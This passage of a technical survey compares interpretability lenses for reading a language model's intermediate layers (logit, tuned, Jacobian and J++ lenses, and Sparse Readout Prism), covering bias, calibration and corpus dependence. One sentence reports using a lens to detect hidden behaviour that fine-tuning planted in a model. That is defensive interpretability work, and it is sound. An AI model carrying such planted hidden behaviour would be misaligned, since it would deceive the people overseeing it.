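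In the same experiment, the state at the answer position before the first layer is only the vector of a formatting token. This vector is the same in every prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt's content. The lens still scored one of "true" and "false" substantially higher than the other, and which one depended on the model. Chlenski and colleagues advise treating that difference as a baseline.

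### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens by correcting these faults in turn.

1. Add a constant vector $b_\ell$ to the state. It stands in for the average of the later updates, where the logit lens has zero.
2. Multiply the state by a matrix $A_\ell$ before adding the constant. The matrix can turn the directions of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer and shrink entries that are too large. The readout becomes
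$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr).$$
3. Choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to $q_\ell$ over a corpus. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is the translator for layer $\ell$. With $A_\ell = I + B_\ell$ and $b_\ell = \bar R_\ell - B_\ell \bar h_\ell$, it would add back the average update and the linearly predictable part of the later updates, omitting only $e_\ell$. The learned values will differ somewhat because the translator is trained to match the output distribution rather than the final state.

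Each translator starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million in total, and took less than an hour on eight graphics processors for a full set of translators. For the largest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has 2.6 million entries, while each layer's own unembedding matrix would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training separate unembedding matrices took longer and often gave worse predictions.

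A probe trained to predict the correct next tokens could pick up facts about the text that the model itself never uses. The tuned lens is instead trained to match the model's own output distribution, including its mistakes, so it is not rewarded for predicting the text better than the model does.

### How well the tuned lens predicts

The tuned lens had much lower marginal bias than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It also had lower perplexity, which measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. In BLOOM-560M, this held with and without nostalgebraist's trick of keeping the last layer.

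*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often each lens ranked the correct next token first.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Part of the gain in the lowest layers may come from the constant alone. At the input embedding, before any layer has run, the tuned lens was right 3.5 percent of the time, against 0.7 percent for the logit lens. Guessing common tokens could achieve much of that 3.5 percent. Outlier dimensions can push a fitted lens towards such guesses. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes an informal attempt to fit a Jacobian lens to GPT-2. At one stage the lens's scores seemed to improve, but only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts,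 the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces, and the fitted weights depended on two of the model's outlier dimensions.

The translators also give evidence of drift. Belrose and colleagues applied each Pythia 12B translator to the other layers and found that it usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss was larger when the covariance matrices of the two layers were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). It was also larger when a translator from a layer with the two outlier dimensions was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

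Fine-tuning seems to change the format very little. Translators trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, their predictions diverged from the final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations there was no significant difference.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's readout most. They removed each direction from the model's state and let the remaining layers run. The effects on the readout and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that was important for the lens but not for the model.

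### When a rising score is not new information

Drift complicates the most common way of using the logit lens, which is to follow a word's score from layer to layer. Suppose a state holds an amount $a_\ell$ of some feature, such as the idea of a flower, along a direction $r_\ell$ of length 1. Leaving normalisation aside, the feature adds $a_\ell\,(u \cdot r_\ell)$ to the logit of a token with row $u$. From one layer to the next, this contribution changes by

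$$(a_{\ell+1} - a_\ell)\,(u \cdot r_\ell) \;+\; a_{\ell+1}\;u \cdot (r_{\ell+1} - r_\ell).$$

The part with $a_{\ell+1} - a_\ell$ reflects a change in how much of the feature the state holds, and the part with $r_{\ell+1} - r_\ell$ reflects a change in the direction in which the state stores it. Suppose the amount stays at 6, the row has length 1, and the cosine between the row and the feature's direction rises from 0.1 to 0.8. This change in direction alone raises the logit from 0.6 to 4.8, which multiplies the word's odds by 67.

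In the 12-layer model, logit lens accuracy rose by 28 points from layer 6 to layer 11, while tuned lens accuracy rose by 20. The difference suggests that roughly 8 points, or nearly a third of the logit lens's increase, came from better readability. The true share could be larger, because an affine map can't undo every change of format, or smaller, if the translators perform some of the later layers' computation.

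*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a bigger gap. In the middle layers, the logit lens had a decoding accuracy of 0.05 to 0.08, while a learned linear lens reached 0.30 to 0.36. The steps that lead from "best" to "worst" became visible only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with the tuned lens. A researcher using only the logit lens would have placed the start of the computation too late in the model.

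Arithmetic provides similar evidence without the tuned lens. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that the digits of a sum could be decoded almost perfectly from states before the stage where the correct next token reliably ranked first. The states already contained the digits, but not yet in the form that the output layer uses.

The same doubt applies to the difference between two words' scores. Körner and colleagues treat a falling margin between the translation and the source word as a sign that a layer promotes copying. But the margin could also fall because the layer moves information about the source word, which the state already held, closer to the output layer's format, and the margin alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

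### Two meanings of "uncalibrated"

Researchers use "uncalibrated" for two separate problems. When Körner and colleagues warn that intermediate states may not be calibrated to the final unembedding, they mean that the states may be in the wrong format for it. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct. For example, 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

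A readout can have the right format and still be badly calibrated in the statistical sense. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first gets 88 percent of their combined probability. Doubling both logits raises its share to 98 percent, so the readout looks much more certain even though the ranking and the evidence are the same.

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, followed this second kind of calibration through Phi-2, a model with 32 layers, on multiple-choice questions. They sorted the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

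$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. The calibration error kept growing until about layer 28 and then fell towards the output. The same probability can therefore correspond to a different chance of being correct at layers 28 and 31, even though the model is about equally accurate at both. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed similar trends.

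Joshi and colleagues interpret this as a phase of overconfidence that the model later corrects. But the probabilities at layer 28 come from the logit lens, and the model never answers from that layer, so some of the overconfidence may come from the lens. In an experiment that supports this possibility, they averaged the directions of the last three layers' updates and added a small multiple of the result to the residual stream. This reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy, even on datasets they had not used to find the direction. A missing average update would explain this result well, because the vector they added resembles the constant $b_\ell$ in the tuned lens, but they did not test that explanation.

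An output in the wrong format can be mistaken for a wrong answer. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the possible answers. On the original articles, accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, while guessing would have given 50 percent. The score was so low because the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of A or B.

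One workaround is to take only the probabilities of A and B and rescale them to add up to 1. The readout then always gives an answer, even in a layer where the two letters together have almost no probability. Singh and colleagues calculated the final layer's calibration error over the full vocabulary and over the two letters alone. On one dataset of original articles, using only the two letters raised the error from 0.016 to 0.021 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.048 to 0.101 for Mistral-7B. The difference could be much larger in the middle layers, where an answer letter seldom ranks first.

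An earlier remedy, from *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), compares a label's probability only with that label's probabilities on other inputs at the same layer. The paper found that a model can favour one label regardless of the input, for example by giving "True" a higher probability than "False" on nearly every question. For a task with $k$ labels, an answer therefore counts as correct if the right label's probability exceeds the $(k-1)/k$ quantile of that label's probabilities over the dataset, which is the median when there are two labels. Raising or stretching a label's probabilities has no effect if their order stays the same. A researcher could likewise check whether the score of 花 at layer 20 is high compared with its scores on other prompts at that layer. The method needs a set of comparable prompts, and the thresholds assume that all labels are about equally common.

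The tuned lens puts all layers on one scale by design. For a given state $h$, the distribution with the lowest expected KL divergence is the average of the final distributions over all texts that lead to that state:

$$q^*_\ell(v \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p(v \mid x) \;\big|\; h_\ell = h\,\bigr].$$

An affine map can only approximate this. To the extent that it succeeds, a probability of 0.3 for "flower" means at both layer 10 and layer 25 that the final layer gives "flower" an average probability of 0.3 after such states. The probabilities are therefore on the scale of the final output, which is also the source of the main objection to the method.

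### What the training can erase

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match a Chinese output would "optimize away" the English they were looking for.

On a corpus of Chinese text, the final layer gives English words very little probability. If the middle layers did represent words in English, an accurate lens would show more English there than the final layer does, and the definition of marginal bias would count the excess as bias. A lens with no marginal bias on that corpus could not show this excess. Low bias therefore helps a researcher who wants the best current forecast of the output, but hinders one who wants to know what language a state resembles.

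A small calculation shows how a translator could replace English with Chinese. Suppose a state contains the meaning "flower" and, separately, the instruction to answer in Chinese. The output rows respond to the meaning but not to the instruction, because it lies at right angles to them. In training, the translator learns that the instruction predicts Chinese tokens. The numbers are invented logits:

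| Token | From the meaning | From the instruction, logit lens | Total, logit lens | From the instruction, tuned lens | Total, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 5 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 花 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +4 | 7 |

The model might not combine the two pieces until layer 30, but the tuned lens can combine them at layer 20 because this only requires addition. Its readout of 花 would correctly predict the output, but would not show that the state was closer to Chinese than to English. If the logit lens ranks "flower" higher, that would not prove the state was closer to English either, because the ranking could come from the output rows.

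The same thing can happen in reasoning. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo. A middle layer might hold "Japan" and "currency", and a translator could add them and show "yen". Gurnee and colleagues made this objection when they introduced the Jacobian lens. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises it, the tuned lens learns correlations rather than causes, and tends to skip to the final answer when the prompt requires an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out.

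Belrose and colleagues' safeguards don't rule this out. Training on the model's own distribution stops the lens from learning information the model lacks, but the lens can still show a result before the model has computed it. The removal experiment wouldn't detect this either, because a lens that inferred "yen" from "Japan" and "currency" would rely on two directions the model also depends on.

Although the tuned lens is trained to imitate the final output, it can still show correct answers that the output lacks. *Overthinking the Truth* studied prompts whose worked examples carry wrong labels. Models often imitate these labels in their final answer, yet the logit lens gives better answers at earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens works too poorly to use. On a task about how two sentences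 relate, accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

This is probably because the translators were fitted on ordinary text, which contains few series of deliberately mislabelled examples, so they had no opportunity to learn that the model would move away from the right answer. Training should correct more thoroughly for predictable changes between layers, and a switch from English-looking states to Chinese output would be far more predictable, at least if the fitting text contained Chinese. This fits the comparison by Bayazit and colleagues, who found more English with the logit lens and more of the task's own language with the tuned lens. But the fitting text matters too, since *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that two translators of a related kind, one fitted on English and one on Chinese, give different results for the same states.

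### Where the choice of lens changes the result

Switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens can reverse some conclusions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether examples that Pythia 12B learned late in training also take more layers to settle on an answer. On a task of judging whether two questions have the same meaning, the rank correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of the eleven tasks, and the logit lens on the other three.

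The logit lens can be a better guide than the tuned lens to where to intervene. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to pick a layer of Gemma-2-2B at which to add a steering vector, a vector meant to push the output towards a particular answer. A search through all 26 layers had already identified the best one for each of five families of tasks. The layer with the best logit-lens readout matched or nearly matched it in four families, while the tuned lens matched it in only one. On analogies, the tuned lens pointed to layer 21 instead of 24, and steering there had only 8 percent of the best possible effect. The paper's explanation is that the logit lens measures the information that steering uses. An added vector travels along the residual stream to the output layer without passing through a translator, so information that only a translator can make readable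 may be of little help.

Other results hardly depend on the lens. Chlenski and colleagues mainly studied how closely different models agree, layer by layer, in their preference for "true" over "false", and how that preference changes when part of the prompt is missing. As a check, they trained tuned lenses on a separate set of the same kind of questions and repeated the analysis on 100 new prompts, and the curves changed little. They call the check exploratory because it used a single training run per lens and only some of the layers.

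The faults of the logit lens should also affect their measure less than most. It takes the difference between two logits, which cancels anything that raises both equally, and then the squared correlation between two models across prompts, which ignores constant offsets and scale. A fixed preference for "true" or a uniformly overconfident layer therefore makes no difference. Only drift that changes the order or relative spacing of the prompts could matter. Both labels are also English words, so the translators had no change of language to learn. Studies of latent language, by contrast, usually plot the probabilities of words such as "flower" and 花 at each layer. Offsets and scale affect those probabilities, and training rewards a translator for favouring the output language.

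## The Jacobian lens and the effect of the fitting text

The tuned lens is trained to predict a model's output, so it can show the final answer at a layer where the model has reached only an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also places one matrix per layer between the state and the output layer. Its matrix comes from measuring how small changes to a state affect later states, a calculation that does not favour correct next-token predictions.

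### From derivatives to a readout

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final state changes when entry $j$ of the state at layer $\ell$ increases by a tiny amount.

1. Run the model on a text and keep its states.
2. For each position $t$, compute the Jacobian of the final state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$ with respect to the state at layer $\ell$. Later positions count because a state that holds the idea of a flower may lead the model to write "flower" several words later.
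3. Average these matrices over positions and texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The readout is then

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from a corpus resembling pretraining data. Once the lens is fitted, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication, but fitting is slow because each text needs a separate backward pass for every entry of the final state. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that fitting the lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took about 11 hours on one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor.

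*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the published code departs from the formula in two ways. The code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each text, where states are atypical because later positions attend to them heavily whatever they contain. The final normalisation cancels the overall scale of the sum, but the sum still gives more weight to positions near the start because more text follows them.

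### Why a derivative differs from a regression

The Jacobian lens and a regression both approximate the later layers by a matrix, so it's not obvious why one should skip ahead to the answer less than the other. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a state holds either 0 or 1 unit of "Japan". The later layers pass "Japan" along unchanged and add 4 units of "yen" if the amount of "Japan" exceeds roughly 0.5.

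Across many texts, a regression is fitted to 4 units of "yen" whenever "Japan" is present and none otherwise. It learns a slope of 4 for "yen" and 1 for "Japan", so "yen" ranks first. The derivative of "yen" is zero whether the amount of "Japan" is 0 or 1, because a tiny change to either amount doesn't cross the threshold. The derivative of "Japan" is 1, so only "Japan" appears. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the same explanation, that an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the further computation.

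Because of the threshold, the Jacobian lens could also miss content that the model uses. If the later layers used "Japan" only to trigger "yen" and did not pass it along, the derivative would be zero for both words, even though the model depended on the state's content.

The two methods would agree under certain conditions. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, says that for a normally distributed vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a smooth function $g$,

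$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)(x-\mu)\bigr].$$

The left side is an average derivative and the right side is a regression slope. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of argument to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out the deviations that arise when states are not normally distributed. Those deviations may be large, since Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real states have heavy tails and outlier dimensions. The final state also depends on earlier positions, which the Jacobian holds fixed, whereas a regression includes whatever they have in common with the current state.

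### What survives the averaging

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow and colleagues showed this for four open models and asked which directions remain strong after averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they split the strength into three factors:

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small push along $v$ has on final states. The factor $\rho_\tau(v)$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the effects on different later positions agree, and $\rho_c(v)$ measures how well the effects agree across contexts. (Their version of the lens averages over later positions only and leaves out the current one.)

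Suppose a push along some direction moves the final state by 10 units in every context. If the state always moves the same way, the average movement is 10 units. If it moves one way in half the contexts and at right angles in the other half, the average is about 7.1. If the two halves move in opposite directions, the average is 0, and the lens misses a direction that matters on every prompt. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text that says "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process the same features differently.

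On text not used for fitting, the strongest directions of the Jacobian lens were more consistent than random directions in all four models. But a direction can have a large, consistent effect even if the states hardly vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction's strength in the lens puts no upper or lower bound on how much of the variation in the states it explains. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the concepts their lens picks out account for at most 10 percent of that variation.

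### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require an unspoken intermediate word. They checked whether the word reached the top $k$ tokens at any layer and summarised the results over a range of $k$. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the readout position was a full stop or a line break and the next token revealed little.

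Gurnee and colleagues, who number layers by depth from 0 to 100, compare the lenses on a prompt whose answer is "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards.

Experiments also tested whether the model uses the directions. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing either older lens's direction. For a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

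The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect, since they didn't design the Jacobian lens to predict the output. But it does mean that readers shouldn't treat the lens's probabilities as the model's current prediction.

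Correcting the format of each layer may explain only a small part of the Jacobian lens's advantage. Gurnee and colleagues also computed versions that measure only the effect on the current position. According to the review of their work, these versions only mildly outperformed the logit lens in recovering intermediate words, so most of the gain came from counting effects on later positions. The test may understate the benefit of correcting the format, because a word counts as recovered if it appears at any layer. The logit lens can therefore miss an intermediate word in earlier layers and still recover it if the word lasts into late layers.

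### Layers where the readout is noisy

The Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues place the useful range at roughly layers 38 to 92 on their scale. Above that range, the readout switches to the next token and all three lenses converge.

They don't know whether the early layers lack content of this kind or hold it in a form that the lens can't read. An experiment that doesn't use the lens offers some evidence that the boundary is real. They replaced a country's input vector with a weighted mixture of two countries' vectors and measured which country the resulting states were closer to. In early layers, the state followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other as the proportions changed. This shows that the model's processing changes around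 that depth, but a better lens might still find such content in earlier layers.

Even within the useful range, Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some readouts, and they have not measured how often this happens. The lens also produces an unordered list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how the model relates them.

### Errors that the new matrix does not remove

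The Jacobian lens corrects for changes in direction between layers, but it has no constant term. Near a typical state $h_0$, the first-order approximation of the final state is

$$h_L(h) \approx h_L(h_0) + J\,(h-h_0) = J h + \bigl[h_L(h_0) - J h_0\bigr].$$

The Jacobian lens keeps $Jh$ and drops the part in brackets. The tuned lens has a constant in its place, which matters a great deal in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity in those layers and that, without the constant, its readout is almost the same as the logit lens's. A missing constant could therefore explain part of the Jacobian lens's poor agreement with the final output, and the Jacobian lens may have a large marginal bias.

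The rows of the output layer still affect the scores as well. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the score of token $t$ is

$$u_t \cdot (J_\ell h_\ell) = (J_\ell^{\top} u_t)\cdot h_\ell,$$

so the lens in effect gives each token a new row, $J_\ell^{\top}u_t$, at every layer. Any advantage from the length of the original row carries over, and the matrix can add another. Suppose $J_\ell$ produces changes five times as large along one output direction as along another. A row with components 0.8 and 0.6 along these directions and a row with components 0.6 and 0.8 both have length 1. Their new lengths are about 4.0 and 3.1. If the strong direction separates English words from one another better than Chinese words, English tokens will tend to get the longer rows. This is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured these lengths by script.

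There is evidence that the Jacobian lens ranks some tokens highly too often. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used it to find words linked to hidden behaviour that fine-tuning had planted in a model. Compared with the logit lens, it improved the target word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but it rarely improved the word's rank when the layers were combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

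The same study had better results with the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices using weights chosen to make known intermediate words readable on a set of practice questions. These weights may be negative. The method also changes the backward pass to limit noise. The target word ranked higher with the J++-lens than with the logit lens in all 12 settings, but the readout depends on the practice questions as well as the fitting text.

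The Jacobian lens is also restricted to single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "ext", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". In tests with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, recovery fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. Concept Lens ranks whole phrases, but it relies on a lens such as this one to score them.

### How much a failure on GPT-2 counts

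An informal replication on GPT-2 found no benefit from the Jacobian lens. The experimenter compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would finally choose, using 60 new prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and at 22 of 23 layers in the next size up (355 million). Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 hardly changed the result for the smaller model.

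The scores also reflected how common each token is. The fixed term in GPT-2's scores had a 0.656 correlation with log token frequency. But both lenses add the same term, so it can't explain why one lens did better than the other. When the experimenter removed it, the target's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the Jacobian lens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so random scores would give a median rank of about 25,000. Without the term, the Jacobian lens did much worse than chance, which suggests a systematic distortion rather than just noise.

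Part of that distortion may come from the first positions of each text. Skipping the first 16 during fitting improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping the first 32 improved it to 408. The logit lens's rank stayed between 1 and 43.

The main comparison is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because Gurnee and colleagues had also found that it is worse at predicting the next token. A second test is more troubling, because it measured effects on later positions, which are supposed to be the lens's strength. At layer 9 of the smallest model, the experimenter scored the five tokens after the next one, and the Jacobian lens again did worse, by about 8 to 9 nats at each distance. A gap of nearly the same size at every distance could come from a constant error in the scores, such as the missing average update, but the experimenter didn't test that.

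The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so another lens has less to correct. Neither test covered unspoken intermediate steps, which a model this small may seldom compute. The review of Gurnee and colleagues' paper reports that the core claims were successfully replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model over 70 times larger than the larger GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in every model, but it is little evidence about whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps in large models.

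### The same states through English and Chinese lenses

The matrix depends on the text used to fit it, which is a more serious problem for research on language. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues call this corpus conditionality. They fitted Jacobian lenses on English and on Chinese web text, using 100 texts per lens, and applied both to the same states from 80 prompts, so any difference between the readouts must come from the lenses.

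They tested four layers of Qwen3.5-9B (21, 24, 26 and 29) and four of Ministral-3-8B (22, 26, 28 and 31). For comparison, they also fitted German lenses and ridge regressions, which are closely related to the tuned lens. The table shows how often the two lenses in each pair disagreed on the top token, from the earliest tested layer to the latest.

| Lenses compared | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
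|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen: English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen: English and Chinese ridge regressions | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen: Jacobian and ridge, both English | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Ministral: English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral: English and other English texts | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral: Chinese and other Chinese texts | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

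The last two rows are the most useful control. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on 1 to 10 percent of prompts, so a random choice of texts can't account for the 64 to 100 percent disagreement between languages. A second English and Chinese pair on Ministral gave almost the same rates as the first.

He, Shen and colleagues did not run this control on Qwen, where they fitted one lens per language. But when they used 300 texts per lens, the disagreement between English and Chinese was still 54 to 79 percent. If the disagreement came mostly from noise in the fits, three times as much text should have clearly reduced it. The German results show that lenses can disagree without a difference in script, although the gap between English and German shrinks much more by the last tested layer.

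For each Qwen prompt, they counted which script appeared most often among the top tokens across layers. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the most common script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This disagreement was less frequent with 300 texts, even though the top tokens differed about as often as before. It never appeared on control prompts whose answers were digits or names written the same way in both languages. A researcher's conclusion about the apparent language of nearly half the prompts could therefore have depended on which lens they used.

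The definition of the lens suggests why this happens. Suppose a state contains the idea of London along one direction. In English text, a small push along that direction makes "London" more likely, and in Chinese text the same push makes 伦敦 more likely. If a share $p$ of the fitting text is English, and the two effects are equally strong, the average Jacobian sends the direction to

$$p\,u_{\text{London}} + (1-p)\,u_{伦敦}.$$

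If the two rows are equally long, "London" scores higher whenever $p$ is above one half. The ranking in this example comes entirely from the mixture of texts, not from any bias toward English in the state. In the terms of Ostrow and colleagues, the direction's effect is consistent within each language but less consistent across both.

The English lens estimates what the state would lead the model to say in English text, and the Chinese lens does the same for Chinese text, so neither is wrong about its own corpus. Fitting a lens requires choosing a population of texts, and no choice is obviously neutral. Gurnee and colleagues used text resembling pretraining data, which is often mostly English. They report that varying the number of texts and which positions counted made little difference to how well the lens worked, but those results don't show what changing the language would do.

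The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so it avoids this problem, but it still has the mismatch between layers. For a fitted lens, the simplest check is to fit it separately on each language under study and report where the readouts agree.

### Comparing features instead of tokens

The top tokens "London" and 伦敦 count as a complete disagreement, although they mean the same thing. He, Shen and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism to find what such tokens have in common. It decomposes the rows of the output layer without changing the lens.

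1. Subtract the average row $\mu$ from every row and scale the results to the same length.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each row by adding up a limited number of directions from a large shared set. They call these directions features. Each row can use at most 128 of them in the main Qwen version and 256 in the Ministral version.
3. Restore the original scale, so that the row of token $v$ becomes

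$$u_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v,$$

where $d_i$ is a feature, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of it in the row, and $r_v$ is what the features fail to rebuild.

4. Take the vector $\tilde h$ that the lens passes to the output layer, and multiply it by each part:

$$u_v\cdot\tilde h = \mu\cdot\tilde h + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(d_i\cdot\tilde h) + r_v\cdot\tilde h.$$

The terms add up exactly to the token's logit. Each model has one set of features for all layers and lenses, so a researcher can compare the contributions to two different tokens.

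In their example, a Chinese prompt says that the capital of China is Beijing and asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens puts "London" first and the Chinese lens puts 伦敦 first. The same feature makes the largest contribution to both scores. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose both rows contain one unit of a shared feature, the row for "London" also contains one unit of feature A, and the row for 伦敦 one unit of feature B:

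| Lens | Shared feature | Feature A | Feature B | London | 伦敦 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on English | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Fitted on Chinese | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 8 |

The top token changes because of the two smaller contributions, while most of each winning score comes from the shared feature.

He, Shen and colleagues measured how often the feature with the largest contribution was the same for both lenses' top tokens:

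| Lenses compared | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English and Chinese | 26% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Qwen: English and German | 36% | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| Ministral: English and Chinese | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| Ministral: English and other English texts | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Ministral: Chinese and other Chinese texts | 84% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

These rates include prompts on which the lenses already agreed on the token. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens, the largest feature was the same in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and 60 to 61 percent on Ministral. So the pattern in the London example is common, but most of the disagreements on Qwen don't follow it.

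Comparing all contributions, not just the largest, gives a similar result. The average cosine similarity between the English and Chinese lenses' contributions was about 0.70 on both models, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for two lenses in the same language on Ministral. Different concepts from the same type of task scored below 0.10, so the overlap isn't just common to all readouts. But the lower similarity across languages shows that the fitting text also changes how much each feature contributes. Looking at features reduces the dependence on the text but doesn't remove it, and it helps least at the earliest layers tested.

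### Where the feature method can fail

The features rebuild the output layer only approximately. Across six models, the rebuilt difference between two logits had the right sign and an error below half its size in 72 to 81 percent of cases. The strongest simpler method scored 9 to 17 percentage points lower. Tokens with close logits were harder to rank, and in tests on five Qwen and Gemma models, the features gave the correct order for the top token and the runner-up 82 percent of the time. When He, Shen and colleagues replaced Ministral's whole output layer with its rebuilt version, the top token stayed the same on 90 percent of states, but for one small Gemma model the figure was only 33 percent. Any report of the results should therefore include the part left over, $r_v\cdot\tilde h$.

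The features also depend on the size of the set, the training method and the random starting point. Two sets can rebuild the same score but divide it differently among their features, so one set's largest feature may correspond to several features in another. Training a set took 6 to 12 hours on one A40 GPU.

This training also uses English text. Half of the training examples are rows drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and the other half favour tokens that the model often predicts on English passages. A penalty also keeps the scores of the top tokens on such passages accurate. The features don't depend on the text used to fit the lens, but they may describe English rows more accurately than Chinese ones. Retraining the features on Chinese passages would test this.

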